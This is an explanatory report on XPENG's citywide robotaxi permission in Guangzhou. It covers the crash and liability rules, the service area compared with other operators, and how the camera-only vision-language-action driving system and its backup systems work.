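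Before the October approval, a passenger who booked with a code was in much the same position as a volunteer in one of Guangzhou's passenger tests. After it, XPENG could carry that passenger in demonstration operation, but rides with an empty driver's seat were still tests, according to He Xiaopeng's description of the November trips. Whether a ride is a test or demonstration operation therefore depends on the permission the car is running under, which a passenger can't tell from the app or the trip.

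### After a crash

The fullest published rules on crashes are in the industry ministry's guide to a separate national programme for approving vehicle models, *智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南（试行）*. The guide doesn't govern cars that run only under a city permission, but it shows how the authorities approach a crash, and it relies on the same traffic law for compensation.

If a robotaxi with a safety operator at the wheel hits a cyclist while the system is driving, the operator must stop, help the cyclist, protect the scene and call the police. If the operator doesn't call them, the company's remote monitoring staff must.

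After a crash, the carmaker and the company running the car have two hours to upload video to the regional monitoring platform. The video must normally cover at least the 15 seconds before the crash and the five seconds after it. The companies also have three working days to give the police a report with data on the system, the road, any faults, and what the operator and passengers were doing. A company that withholds this material, or submits it late without good reason, bears responsibility for the accident. This gives companies a strong incentive to comply, because they hold most of the evidence.

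Guangzhou's 2020 rules allowed more time but required a longer recording. Cars had to store video and data from the 90 seconds before a crash and the 30 seconds after it. The company had 24 hours to report the crash to the outside body and hand over the driving data. Once the police had decided who was responsible, the company had ten days to submit that finding and an analysis of the causes.

The police use this evidence to decide responsibility for the crash, and may impound the car and commission a technical examination. Guangzhou's 2020 rules held the test driver legally responsible as the driver even while the system was driving, and the company was also liable if it was partly responsible. The national guide takes a similar approach to traffic offences. The police deal with the safety operator unless they can establish that the system caused the offence, in which case they pursue the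 companies involved.

Compensation for the cyclist is handled separately, and the insurers pay first. The guide requires the compulsory cover that every car in China needs, plus at least 5 million yuan of accident liability insurance per car. Guangzhou set the same figure in 2020, and Shantou also uses it. Passengers need separate cover, for which Nanjing requires at least 1 million yuan per seat or per person.

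If the insurance isn't enough, Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law determines who pays the rest. Suppose the cyclist's losses exceed the cover by 1 million yuan. If the cyclist did nothing wrong, the robotaxi's side owes the full million. If the cyclist was partly at fault, the robotaxi's side owes less. If the robotaxi's side was not at fault, it owes at most 10 per cent, or 100,000 yuan, and nothing if the cyclist caused the collision deliberately. In a crash between two motor vehicles, each side pays according to its fault.

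If a robotaxi and a cyclist collide, the company running the robotaxi pays any compensation its side owes. It can then recover money from anyone whose fault contributed to the crash, including the carmaker, the developer of the driving system, a supplier of equipment or infrastructure, and the safety operator. The cyclist can therefore claim without first working out whether a camera, the software or a person failed. XPENG builds the car and develops the driving system, so if it also runs the service, it can recover money mainly from its suppliers. If a partner runs the service, the partner pays first and can then claim against XPENG if XPENG was at fault.

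The Supreme People's Court supported this approach in a September 2026 opinion that applies to automated cars in general. As *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* summarises it, courts should decide compensation under the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law. If a defect in the car caused the crash, product liability claims against the manufacturer and seller remain possible. Courts can also order manufacturers, operators and others who hold the data to hand over complete and accurate driving records, which helps injured people who couldn't otherwise obtain them.

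### Suspension and withdrawal

Under Guangzhou's 2020 rules, the outside body suspended tests after a crash or loss of control, whoever was to blame. It lifted the suspension only after it had received the police finding (or, for a loss of control, the company's own report) and completed an assessment. But if a crash had damaged only property and the company wasn't responsible, the car could go back on the road as soon as the company had submitted the police finding.

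The bureaus withdrew the permission altogether in more serious cases. These included running a red light or driving the wrong way, if the offence was serious enough for the police to suspend a driver's licence or detain someone. The bureaus also withdrew it after a crash that injured people or wrecked a vehicle, if the company was responsible. The company then had to return all its temporary plates, correct the problem and apply for a new assessment.

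The 2021 scheme also allowed the city to suspend or withdraw the permission of companies that broke the rules, caused accidents or endangered the public, according to Yicai Global. This gave the authorities more discretion than the road-test rules did. XPENG's October permission almost certainly includes a similar power, but the company hasn't disclosed what would trigger it.

Under the national guide, the police can alert the city's authorities if the driving system causes three offences that each carry at least three penalty points, or after two crashes in which the automated car bears at least equal responsibility. If the authorities then find a safety risk, every car with the same model and version of the system must stop using it, even if the fault appeared in only one car, until the manufacturer has fixed the problem and passed an assessment.

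A single crash that kills someone or seriously injures three or more people can end a model's participation in the programme, if the driving system caused it and the car's side bears the main responsibility. The manufacturer must then switch off automated driving in the cars concerned.

### City permissions and national approval of models

That programme is the national pilot for intelligent connected vehicles, which four ministries began in 2023. In the pilot, the industry ministry decides whether to accept a model with automated driving as a product that can be registered for road use, as it did when it first approved Level 3 cars in December 2025. A city permission such as XPENG's lets a company try out particular cars in one place, and the robotaxi permissions XPENG has announced all concern testing or operating in Guangzhou.

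In the pilot, a carmaker partners with a company that will use the cars. The carmaker has to show that the model is safe in simulation, on a closed course and on public roads, without changing the relevant software or hardware during the tests. Road tests in the pilot follow the 2021 rules wherever the guide has no provision. If the ministry approves the model, the carmaker's partner can register the cars with the police but can't sell or mortgage them during the pilot. The host city chooses the roads, and the cars must be unable to drive themselves anywhere else.

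National approval would give XPENG's robotaxi a firmer legal status, but the pilot's rules are in some ways stricter than XPENG's existing practice in Guangzhou. The safety operator must sit in the driver's seat, so rides like those in November, when the seat was empty, would break the rules. The carmaker needs the ministry's approval for every update to the automated driving software, which could slow a company that improves its system often. A company that uses the cars for paid transport also needs the ordinary operating licence for that trade.

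Some cities link their own permissions to national vehicle approval. Shanghai's new rules require commercial services to have approved and registered vehicles as well as the usual transport qualifications, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. The Xiamen draft requires the industry bureau to check whether each car has national approval. If Guangzhou has a similar requirement, XPENG could run its demonstration under the city's permission but would need the ministry's approval before starting commercial operation.

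Apart from the mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, the main change to the national rules is a proposed revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which includes nine articles on automated vehicles. The national legislature published the draft on 28 August 2026 and took comments until 26 September.

The draft would shift responsibility for traffic offences from the person in the car to the company that made it. According to the *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving*, an unofficial guide to the text, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for any offence that happens while the automated system is active, unless it proves that the system had nothing to do with the offence. This would remove an obstacle for robotaxis with an empty driver's seat, because police would no longer need to find a human driver to penalise.

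New models would have to pass a test of whether they follow traffic rules before they could be produced or imported, and they would need controls to prevent automated driving outside the conditions they were designed for. After a crash, the police could retrieve the car's data, and companies would have to cooperate. After a joint risk assessment, the authorities could suspend or ban a system or require a recall.

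The draft was still pending in late November. A police standard on safe driving in tests and demonstrations has been in force since July 2026, but its title mentions only road testing and demonstration application, the same two stages as the 2021 rules. In September, nine central agencies published an industry plan that aims for large-scale use of automated driving by 2030 and calls for revising the laws on traffic, road transport and insurance. Until those revisions pass, demonstration operation remains a local permission, and XPENG would need separate approval to offer the same service in another city.

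## Citywide: the permitted area and the area served

XPENG has permission to run its robotaxi service throughout Guangzhou (广州全域), but passengers can order a YOYO car only in parts of the city. XPENG decides how much of the permitted area to serve. That area may be smaller than the whole city, because Guangzhou has opened only some of its roads to automated vehicles.

Guangzhou covers about 7,434 square kilometres, between four and five times the area of Greater London, and has eleven districts. The dense centre takes up a small part of the city. Conghua and Zengcheng, in the north-east and east, have large areas of hills and farmland, and Nansha lies on the Pearl River estuary in the far south.

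### The roads open to automated vehicles

By July 2026, Guangzhou had opened 1,375 test roads with a one-way length of about 2,662 kilometres, according to 夏's *场景供给再扩容，覆盖全赛道！广州加速冲刺万亿“智车之城”* (2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily article. The roads were in eight districts and the airport economic zone, a development area around Baiyun International Airport. 夏 doesn't name the eight districts, but up to three of Guangzhou's 11 districts may have had no test roads.

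The network had 827 roads in June 2024, with a length of 3,328 kilometres in both directions, or about 1,664 kilometres one way, according to *2024广州智慧城市基础设施与智能网联汽车协同发展白皮书* (2024) by 广州市新型城市基础设施建设试点工作联席会议办公室, the city office that coordinates smart infrastructure. The one-way length grew by about 60 per cent in two years.

The open roads include parts of the city centre, and there are continuous test areas in Nansha, Huangpu and Huadu, according to 新华网's *广州发布第三批示范应用场景目录！覆盖智能网联全赛道场景* (2026). The open roads probably leave out much of Guangzhou. Shanghai's 5,239 kilometres of test roads covered only about a third of that city at the end of 2025, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development* (2026). Guangzhou covers a larger area and seems to have a shorter network, although the two cities may measure length differently.

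Guangzhou grades its test roads into three classes by traffic and speed limits. These classes seem to cover only ordinary roads, with expressways counted separately. 夏 lists ten expressway test roads, with a one-way length of 263 kilometres, and cites a city statistic for "class-three ordinary roads", a term that would make little sense if the classes included expressways.

"Citywide" most likely means all the ordinary roads that Guangzhou has opened. XPENG's permit for passenger tests with the G9 in 2023 covered all the city's general testing roads, and other cities' rules limit trial services to designated roads or routes. If so, XPENG may operate across districts, but only on the opened roads. The permitted area might also grow as the city opens more roads, without XPENG needing a new approval.

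The permission presumably stops at the city limits. In January 2026, Guangzhou and five nearby cities (Shenzhen, Zhuhai, Foshan, Dongguan and Zhongshan) began to recognise each other's qualifications for road testing and demonstration application. As 夏 describes it, the arrangement doesn't cover demonstration operation, so XPENG can't count on taking YOYO passengers into Foshan, whose built-up area merges with Guangzhou's.

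### Where YOYO runs

No map of YOYO's service area, list of pick-up points or hours of service has been found. Before the approval, 快科技 reported that the cars ran in a designated part of Guangzhou, without naming a district. XPENG had planned a passenger service in Huangpu in 2023, but it hasn't said whether YOYO runs there.

The approval didn't immediately enlarge the service area. XPENG promised to widen it gradually, and according to the company text that 闫 published, its work during the trial will include placing pick-up and drop-off points. This suggests that passengers board at set points rather than at any address they choose.

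The only destination named in reports is XPENG's technology park. IT之家 reported that robotaxis brought guests there for the anniversary party. XPENG arranged those trips, so they don't show that an ordinary passenger can book a ride there.

Starting in a few busy neighbourhoods is practical because a new service can offer short waits there with far fewer cars. If XPENG spread 100 cars evenly across Guangzhou, each would have to cover about 74 square kilometres, and passengers would face long waits. Staff also have to be close enough to reach a stranded car.

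XPENG's promised public opening in December won't necessarily widen the area served, because the company could admit anyone who downloads the app and still operate on the same streets.

### Expressways, the airport and the railway stations

XPENG hasn't said whether YOYO may take passengers on expressways, to the airport or to the main railway stations. Its text on the approval doesn't mention any of them.

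Guangzhou's 2025 Regulation supports the use of intelligent connected vehicles on highways and at airports and railway stations, as Qiu reported, but it doesn't give any particular company access. Permission to use the roads might not be enough to serve a terminal, because a robotaxi company also needs somewhere to stop there.

Expressways matter most for the airport, which lies well north of the centre and is quickest to reach by expressway. If Guangzhou does treat expressways as a separate category, a company with access to classes one to three could still be unable to use expressways. XPENG's Level 3 test licence for expressways doesn't cover the robotaxi.

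Automated vehicles in Guangzhou have also been tested relatively little at high speed. 夏 reports that 20 companies had driven 26.33 million kilometres in tests there, over 1.42 million hours. That averages about 18.5 kilometres per hour. The totals may include slow vehicles such as street sweepers, and time spent stationary, but the average suggests that most of the testing took place on city streets.

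"Citywide" therefore doesn't rule out trips to the airport, which another company has already offered, but there is no evidence that XPENG offers them.

### Pony.ai, from Nansha to the airport

Pony.ai, a self-driving developer with a base in Guangzhou, got a taxi business licence in 2022 and began carrying paying passengers in Nansha. It kept a safety operator behind the wheel at first, according to GDToday's *Inside a futuristic driverless taxi in Guangzhou* (2024).

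On 3 January 2024, Pony.ai began paid rides in Nansha without staff in the car. GDToday's *'Fully driverless' taxis start operation in Nansha, Guangzhou* (2024) reported that it was the only company the district had selected for this pilot. Passengers booked through the PonyPilot+ app between 8:00 and 22:30 and paid the city's standard taxi fare.

To reach that stage, a company needed permits for remote testing and for passenger testing, then admission to the commercial pilot. XPENG has since gone through similar steps, but its November rides with an empty driver's seat were still tests. Pony.ai had offered paid driverless rides in one district almost three years earlier.

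In February 2025, Pony.ai opened routes between downtown Guangzhou, Baiyun Airport and Guangzhou South, the city's main high-speed railway station. Qiu called them a "demonstration operation line", and the company said it was starting to charge fares there. An employee later said the fares matched ordinary taxi fares and each car made up to 15 trips a day, according to Xinhua's *Driverless technology offers new travel experience for residents* (2025). At 15 trips a day, one car would take about five months to complete the 2,200 trial orders that XPENG had reported by 8 October 2026.

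It is less clear whether these routes ran without a safety operator. Xinhua calls the cars driverless, but neither Xinhua nor Qiu says who, if anyone, sat in the front. The January 2024 service in Nansha doesn't settle this, because a company can have different permissions for different roads.

Pony.ai's routes crossed several districts more than a year and a half before XPENG's approval, but they connected particular places and may not have allowed pickups everywhere along the way. XPENG's permission appears broader in that respect.

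### Whether other companies are confined to parts of the city

郑 wrote that XPENG may run a demonstration service throughout Guangzhou, while most companies may only test, and only in parts of the city. 孙 similarly wrote in *小鹏Robotaxi获批广州全域L4示范运营资质* (2026) that XPENG was no longer confined to one part of the city. Neither reporter named a company that is still restricted to part of Guangzhou.

Guangzhou began with separate areas. The title of its 2021 policy refers to trying out services "area by area", and XPENG's new qualification has the same name as the trial stage in that policy. By early 2023, Huangpu had issued one notice of its own for demonstrations and was processing others, according to China Daily's *Huangpu to add 30 new test roads for intelligent connected vehicles*. A company with only a Huangpu or Nansha qualification would fit 郑's description.

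But 郑 compares the area and the stage of permission at once. Test permits weren't always local, as XPENG's G9 permit shows, and Pony.ai had also gone beyond testing and a single district by February 2025. The comparison fairly describes how trial services began in Guangzhou, but it is unproven for October 2026.

Checking this would require the current permits of Pony.ai, WeRide and Baidu's Apollo Go. None of the documents or reports found shows what any of the three is allowed to do in Guangzhou in late 2026, and the evidence on WeRide and Baidu is particularly old.

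By early 2022, WeRide, another Guangzhou developer, had carried more than 180,000 robotaxi passengers in Huangpu over two years, according to China Daily's *Huangpu to open 55 additional roads for ICV testing*. By 2025 it was also running an automated minibus outside Huangpu, around the Canton Tower, but a minibus on a fixed loop needs much less freedom of movement than a taxi.

Baidu, the internet company that runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, had more than 100 automated vehicles in Huangpu in early 2022, including buses, street sweepers and delivery vehicles as well as passenger cars. They operated in Guangzhou Science City, the China-Singapore Guangzhou Knowledge City and on two islands.

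The table gives the latest position found for each company. Only the XPENG row describes late 2026.

| Company | Permitted area | Safety operator | Fares | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPENG YOYO, December 2026 | Whole city, according to XPENG | Probably at the wheel in demonstration operation; driver's seat empty in some tests | One yuan in some staff trials; no public fare announced | Invitation code; public opening promised for December |
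| Pony.ai, 2024–2025 | Nansha, plus routes between the centre, airport and South Station | None in the car in Nansha; unclear on the other routes | Ordinary taxi fares | Booking by app |
| WeRide, 2022 | Full extent unknown; robotaxis ran in Huangpu | Unknown | Unknown | Carried passengers; terms unknown |
| Apollo Go, 2022 | Full extent unknown; Baidu's vehicles ran in parts of Huangpu | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

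The gaps don't mean that the companies lack permission. All three may well have gained wider permits since, and Guangzhou's network of open roads has grown considerably. XPENG is joining many other automated vehicles in the city, which had 966 of all types in testing or demonstration by July 2026.

### Why district boundaries matter

Suppose someone in Nansha wants to catch a train at Guangzhou South, in the neighbouring district of Panyu. A robotaxi permitted only in Nansha would have to drop the passenger at the district boundary, and the passenger would need another vehicle to finish the trip. Few people would choose that over an ordinary taxi. A robotaxi permitted in both districts and on the roads between them could drive to the station and pick up its next passenger there.

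A district-only permit excludes more trips than its area might suggest, because a trip has to both start and end inside the district. If a permit covered half of all the places people travel between, and they travelled at random, only a quarter of trips would qualify. Real trips tend to be short, so the true share would be higher. The excluded trips would often be longer ones, including many to stations and the airport.

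Boundaries also make it harder to use cars efficiently, because demand moves during the day, for example towards offices in the morning and restaurants in the evening. A company with a citywide permit can send its cars where demand is, while one confined to a residential district may have idle cars at noon.

XPENG gains these advantages only as it expands the service area. If YOYO serves only a few neighbourhoods, the citywide permission doesn't help a passenger whose destination is outside them. Expansion could then add trips quickly, because each new neighbourhood allows journeys to and from all the existing ones as well as trips within it.

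### Whether the permission is a first

XPENG followed Pony.ai, which by February 2025 had run robotaxis in Guangzhou as a demonstration operation, charged for rides, linked several districts and carried paying passengers without staff in the car. Paid driverless services are no longer rare in China, where 26 cities had approved one by July 2026, according to 观点新媒体's *华龙证券发布Robotaxi研报 小鹏获批广州全域L4级示范运营* (2026), a summary of research by the broker Hualong Securities.

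XPENG may be the first company with a single permission for demonstration operations across all of Guangzhou. 郑's comparison suggests this, but confirming it would require the other companies' current permits. In its own text on the approval, XPENG doesn't claim to be the first, and it probably would have if it were.

XPENG has a stronger claim to being first among carmakers. 郑 describes the GX robotaxi as the first Level 4 robotaxi from a Chinese carmaker that developed the whole system itself and fits the equipment on the production line. If that is right, XPENG is probably the first to gain citywide permission in Guangzhou for a robotaxi whose body and driving system both come from the same carmaker. GAC, a state-owned local carmaker, is also in the field. According to the city's white paper, it was in one of the first nine groups that the ministries chose for the national pilot in June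 2024.

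## How the car drives with cameras and no lidar

XPENG's robotaxi relies on cameras, and a neural network turns their images into a path for the car to follow. Baidu's Apollo Go and Pony.ai also use lidar and high-definition maps, which record lanes, signs and road edges in detail in advance, according to 快科技's report on the approval. XPENG uses neither, which saves money and should make it easier to take the car to new cities. However, the car has less information to check its cameras against.

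### Cameras and chips

Cameras may not be the car's only sensors. XPENG calls its approach "pure vision", and the electric vehicle news site Electrek (2025) described it as vision-only. But *XPeng Announces Robotaxis, Updated ADAS, New Robot, and New Flying Car* (2025), Inside China Auto's account of the same event, also mentions radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves. The two accounts could both be right if radar serves a separate function, such as emergency braking, while the driving model uses only the cameras. In XPENG's research papers, the driving models get their view of the road from cameras alone, usually seven.

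Four Turing chips that XPENG designed process the images on board. XPENG puts their combined computing power at 3,000 TOPS (trillion operations per second) and calls this the highest of any car in the world. According to Electrek, the private version of the GX has the same four chips and driving model.

TOPS measures how many simple calculations a chip can do per second. It doesn't determine how well a car drives, or even how quickly it reacts. XPENG's Foundation Model Team (2026), in *TuringPAI*, ran the main part of one driving model with different software on the same chip, so the TOPS rating didn't change. That part took 344 milliseconds with the chipmaker's standard software at full precision, and 70 with XPENG's own. A third set-up took 180 milliseconds, but rounding errors made its output very different from the correct one.

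The 3,000 TOPS rating limits how large a model the car can run in the time available. XPENG hasn't disclosed how much of that capacity its driving model uses, or whether some of the chips are backups.

### From camera image to steering command

The neural network is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which combines visual perception with the reasoning abilities of large models trained on images and text. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of the field, describes such models as particularly promising for rare and ambiguous situations.

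XPENG hasn't published the design of the robotaxi's model, but its papers on related models show roughly how the car would respond if it were about to turn right and a pedestrian stepped off the kerb.

The seven cameras cover the full circle around the car, with two facing forwards, two on each side and one at the back. They record 12 frames per second. An image encoder, the part of the network that processes pictures, divides each frame into small patches. It converts each patch into a token, a list of numbers that represents what the patch contains. *TuringViT* (XPENG Foundation Model Team, 2026) presents an encoder that uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

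The main network combines the tokens from all the cameras with those from the preceding frames, the car's speed and the instruction to turn right. Having several frames lets it detect that the pedestrian is moving towards the road. XPENG trained it to respond to such scenes using recordings of human driving. For VLA 2.0 Lite, the smaller version for private cars, XPENG used about 298,000 hours (34 years) of recordings.

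The network then produces a path, which in VLA 2.0 Lite is 72 points covering the next six seconds. If a pedestrian is in the way, the points should get closer together before the crossing, which means the car slows down. Control software converts the path into a steering angle and a braking force. The GX has steer-by-wire, so the angle reaches the steering motor as an electrical signal, without a mechanical link to the steering wheel.

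A twelfth of a second later, the network produces a new path from new images. The car therefore follows only the start of each path, which is the most accurate part. On recorded drives, VLA 2.0 Lite's planned position after two seconds differed from the human driver's by an average of 36 centimetres along the road and 7 centimetres sideways. After six seconds, the differences were 2.7 metres and 40 centimetres. These differences aren't necessarily mistakes, since two good drivers may brake at different moments.

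### What XPENG removed in the second generation

Some VLA models put their reasoning into words before they act. For the right turn, such a model might first write that a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb and the car needs to slow down, then use that sentence to plan a path. This takes time because the model generates text piece by piece. The sentence also leaves out details that matter for steering, such as exactly where the pedestrian's feet are.

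XPENG's second-generation model, VLA 2.0, turns images into actions without first translating them into language. The company said this change reduced the system's response time to below 80 milliseconds, according to Industrial News' *XPENG starts production of Robotaxi platform*.

In an experiment by XPENG and two universities, a model that first wrote out its reasoning in text took 4,587 milliseconds per decision, while one that didn't took 74 (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *AUGUstus*). At 60 kilometres per hour, a car covers 76 metres in the longer time and just over one metre in the shorter. Both models ran on a data-centre processor, so this isn't the delay of XPENG's first generation, but no car could drive in city traffic with a delay of several seconds.

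The same researchers warn that a model that outputs actions directly may neglect what it has learned about the world and act in ways that are unsafe and hard to explain. On a public benchmark, their model scored 89.2 out of 100 when it learned only from actions and 90.6 when it also learned to write explanations. To keep this gain without making the car wait for an explanation, they trained the model to produce the action first and then the explanation, so on the road it can stop once it has a path. The most useful explanations described where other road users were and where they were heading.

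XPENG has also tried a shorter language in *XCoT-VLA* (2026), by the Foundation Model Team. The model chooses two to six tokens from a fixed list before it generates a path. For a right turn with a pedestrian nearby, the tokens could be "prepare to turn right", "decelerate" and "yield to a hazard". With such tokens, the average error along the road fell from 1.65 to 1.32 metres. Engineers can also read the tokens afterwards to help find out why a car braked.

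At least the Lite version of VLA 2.0 contains a language model, although XPENG's description could suggest otherwise. The camera tokens pass through the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open language model. XPENG removed the step of writing a sentence, so the part that generates the path uses the language model's output directly. The full model in the robotaxi may have a different structure.

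### Predicting the scene before choosing a path

XPENG presented an updated VLA 2.0 in August 2026. Liu Xianming, the head of XPENG's General Intelligence Center, said the main change was adding time to the model, according to Lei Tech, a Chinese technology site that attended the event. The earlier version represented the space around the car, and the new one also represents how things in that space are changing.

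*X-Mind* (June 2026), a paper by another XPENG team, shows one way to do this. Its model predicts how the scene will develop before it chooses a path. It draws this prediction as a simple overhead sketch showing only vehicles, lane markings, traffic lights, the speed limit and the planned route. Twelve future frames of the sketch take 96 tokens, compared with 3,584 for the team's version based on camera images. The sketch increased computing time by about 10 per cent, but it reduced the average sideways error by 26 per cent and the error along the road by 9 per cent.

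In the right-turn example, the sketch could show the pedestrian in the middle of the crossing as the car arrives. But XPENG hasn't confirmed that the August update uses this method.

### Fitting a large model onto a car

Seven cameras that record 12 frames per second produce far more tokens than a car's computer can process in time. Internet Info Agency reported that XPENG uses token compression and distillation to run its model on less powerful hardware.

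*TuringPAI* describes how VLA 2.0 Lite compresses images. An image of 1,024 by 512 pixels, divided into 16-pixel patches, would produce 2,048 tokens. The model first condenses neighbouring patches, which leaves 512 tokens per image. It then collects the information from four successive frames, 2,048 tokens in total, into about 150 summary tokens and passes only these to the language model.

Another method, pruning, discards the least important tokens. FastDriveVLA, by XPENG and Peking University, keeps vehicles, pedestrians and road signs and discards background, according to the survey *Transformer-Based Autonomous Driving Models and Deployment-Oriented Compression*. TechEDT's *XPENG achieves AI breakthrough in autonomous driving research* reports that this cut the computing load by a factor of 7.5. The risk is that the model discards something that turns out to matter, such as a loose wheel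 on the hard shoulder.

XPENG's compression must lose some input information if 150 tokens replace 2,048, although the company claims it sacrifices none. The loss seems to be small. In *TuringPAI*, the summary tokens changed the average path errors by no more than 1.2 per cent. In simulation, the share of frames that a collision detector flagged rose from 0.258 to 0.263 per cent. The risk of being hit from behind fell slightly, while the risk of hitting something at the roadside rose slightly.

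In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the output of a large "teacher" model. The teacher outputs probabilities, which contain more information than a single correct answer. If it assigns a blurred shape a 70 per cent probability of being a pedestrian and 25 per cent of being a cyclist, the student also learns that the two can look alike. XPENG used distillation while VLA 2.0 Lite was learning general image and text skills, before it learned to drive.

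The robotaxi runs the full model but may still compress its tokens, because even 3,000 TOPS can be too little to process seven video streams.

### Whether the papers describe the robotaxi

None of these papers specifies the robotaxi's design. *TuringPAI* comes closest to describing a product that customers will use, but it covers a version for private cars with NVIDIA's Orin-X chip. XPENG had scheduled but not yet released that version when the paper came out.

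*X-World* (XPENG GWM Team, 2026) describes a simulator used to test VLA 2.0. It generates video for all seven cameras and adapts it to what the car does. In one test, the engineers took a recording of an uneventful drive and added a cyclist who darts out from behind a black car. The driving model stopped in time. The team also reports that VLA 2.0 typically did worse with people hidden from view at junctions and with indecisive lane changes in dense traffic. These results date from March 2026, before the August update and before the robotaxi carried its first passengers.

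| Paper | Subject | Connection with the robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| *TuringPAI* | VLA 2.0 Lite for private cars | Smaller relative of the robotaxi's model |
| *TuringViT* | Image encoder | Probably in use, as XPENG calls it a foundation for all its AI systems |
| *X-World* | Simulator for testing and training VLA 2.0 | Used in development, not in the car |
| *X-Mind* | Predicting the scene before acting | Unconfirmed; tested on recorded drives |
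| *XCoT-VLA* | Short action tokens in place of sentences | Unconfirmed; tested on recorded drives |
| Ye and colleagues | Explanations used only in training | Unconfirmed; preliminary test in a car in Guangzhou |

The papers are good evidence of what XPENG's engineers can build and which problems they are working on. They can't establish how well the robotaxi drives, especially because most of the results come from XPENG's own data and simulations.

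### What 80 milliseconds means on the road

At 60 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 80 milliseconds. If a human driver takes a full second to react, the car travels 16.7 metres in that time.

The car can't react to something before a camera has recorded it. At 12 frames per second, a pedestrian who appears just after one frame isn't recorded for up to 83 milliseconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels as much as 1.4 metres. The network may also need several frames to recognise that the pedestrian is about to cross. The brakes then need time to build up pressure, and a car that slows by 7 metres per second every second needs about 20 metres to stop from 60 km/h.

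XPENG hasn't said which of these steps its figure includes, and published response times don't all cover the same ones. *TuringPAI* reports 70 milliseconds for the main network alone, excluding image preparation and path generation. Ye and colleagues report 83 milliseconds for their whole system in a car. A response time of 80 milliseconds is fast enough for city driving on any of these definitions, but it measures only how soon the car acts, not whether its decision is right.

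### Backups for steering, braking and power

With steer-by-wire, a passenger couldn't steer the car by hand if the electronics failed, so the car needs a second way to steer. It also needs a second way to brake.

XPENG advertises "sixfold" redundancy, which according to 快科技 covers steering, braking, power supply and other key systems. This probably means that six systems each have a backup, not that there are six copies of each. Ian's November 2025 report lists six: perception, steering, braking, communications, energy and computing. Electrek and Inside China Auto both describe the hardware as dual.

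XPENG hasn't published the layout of the car's backup steering and brakes. In cars with such backups, the steering usually has two sets of motor windings and electronics, either of which can turn the wheels. Each set needs its own power supply, because both would fail if they shared a battery cable and it broke. A second brake unit can stop the car if the main one fails, though perhaps less gently.

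XPENG says the car can switch to a backup within 100 milliseconds. At 60 kilometres per hour, it travels about 1.7 metres in that time. If the steering fails at that speed in a bend with a 100-metre radius and the wheels straighten, the car is less than two centimetres off its line after 100 milliseconds, but it is also pointing slightly the wrong way and has to correct that. If the brakes fail during an emergency stop, the car needs up to 1.7 metres more to stop.

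These distances are small if the car detects the fault immediately. A plausible but wrong reading from a steering-angle sensor is harder to detect than a motor that stops responding, and it is unclear whether XPENG's 100 milliseconds include detection time.

Private XPENG cars may not have all these backups. Ian reported that the company's top consumer models would lack robotaxi-grade hardware, although the private GX now shares the robotaxi's chips and steer-by-wire system.

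Backups of this kind protect against broken parts but not against errors by the driving model, because two computers running the same model on the same images will make the same mistake.

### The argument over lidar

The first argument for leaving lidar out is cost, but this is a better reason for private cars than for robotaxis, which can spread the cost over many trips. Notebookcheck, a technology site, describes the sensors as expensive, and XPENG wants to build its robotaxi on the same production line as its private cars. If a set of lidar sensors cost 10,000 yuan and a robotaxi made 15 trips a day, as Pony.ai's cars in Guangzhou have done on busy days, the sensors would add less than 0.4 yuan to the cost of each trip over five years.

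XPENG's better argument is that its private cars and robotaxis should have the same sensors, so that the private cars can supply training data in the form the robotaxis need. The company delivers far more cars in a quarter than any robotaxi fleet contains. Liu Xianming has put the training data for VLA 2.0 at 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes), according to Longport's *Pushing the second generation VLA, XPeng bets on both mass-produced cars*, an article on an investor site.

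More data helps only if the model can learn enough from it. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) found that large VLA models can do worse than smaller, specialised ones when they learn only from the driver's actions, because an action contains far less information than the images. Most driving is also uneventful. In the *X-World* data, the car was driving normally 75 per cent of the time and standing still for another 21 per cent, leaving about 4 per cent for everything else, such as hard acceleration.

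XPENG has an answer to both problems. *DriveVLA-W0* also found that models benefit more from extra data if they have to predict future images, and *X-Mind* applies a similar idea. XPENG can also generate rare events in its simulator. This makes the argument from data fairly convincing as a reason to have many cameras on the road, but a company could train on camera data from its private cars and still add lidar to its robotaxis as a separate check.

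Supporters of camera-only driving reply that a second type of sensor creates conflicts. In heavy spray, lidar may detect an obstacle where the camera shows an open road. The car may brake unnecessarily if its software relies on the lidar, but the lidar is no help if the software ignores it. A camera-only car avoids this conflict, but it also has no other type of sensor to check its cameras against. When two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, and the car can slow down until it has more information.

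The main technical weakness of cameras is that they record the direction light comes from but not how far it has travelled, so a nearby child and an adult further away can fill the same part of an image. The network has to estimate distance from context, movement and differences between the cameras' images, whereas lidar measures it directly by timing a laser pulse. *X-Mind* lists ambiguous depth among the problems of camera images.

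In *TuringPAI*, the image-and-language model behind VLA 2.0 Lite misjudged distances by an average of 14.6 per cent on a standard set of indoor photographs, or about 44 centimetres for an object three metres away. Two general-purpose models had average errors of 38 and 70 per cent. The test doesn't measure how well the robotaxi judges distances of 50 metres on a road, because it used indoor scenes and the model hadn't yet been trained to drive.

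XPENG could fairly reply that a car can find a safe path without perfect measurements, just as people drive without knowing the distance to the car ahead in metres. The small errors in VLA 2.0 Lite's two-second paths support this, but they are averages over mostly ordinary driving, so they don't rule out a few errors large enough to cause a crash.

Darkness, glare and rain make driving with cameras harder. A camera depends on light from street lamps, headlights or the sun, and a low sun can wash out part of the image. Lidar emits its own light, so darkness hardly affects it, although heavy rain and fog scatter the pulses. In one night scene in *TuringPAI*, the traffic signal and the lights of the car ahead had the most influence on the path, and the dark surroundings had little. That was reasonable in this scene, but an unlit obstacle would be in the dark part of the image. The paper's main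 results combine all conditions, so they don't show how much accuracy falls at night. XPENG can simulate night and rain in *X-World*, but generated video may not reproduce the effects of a wet lens or direct glare on a real camera.

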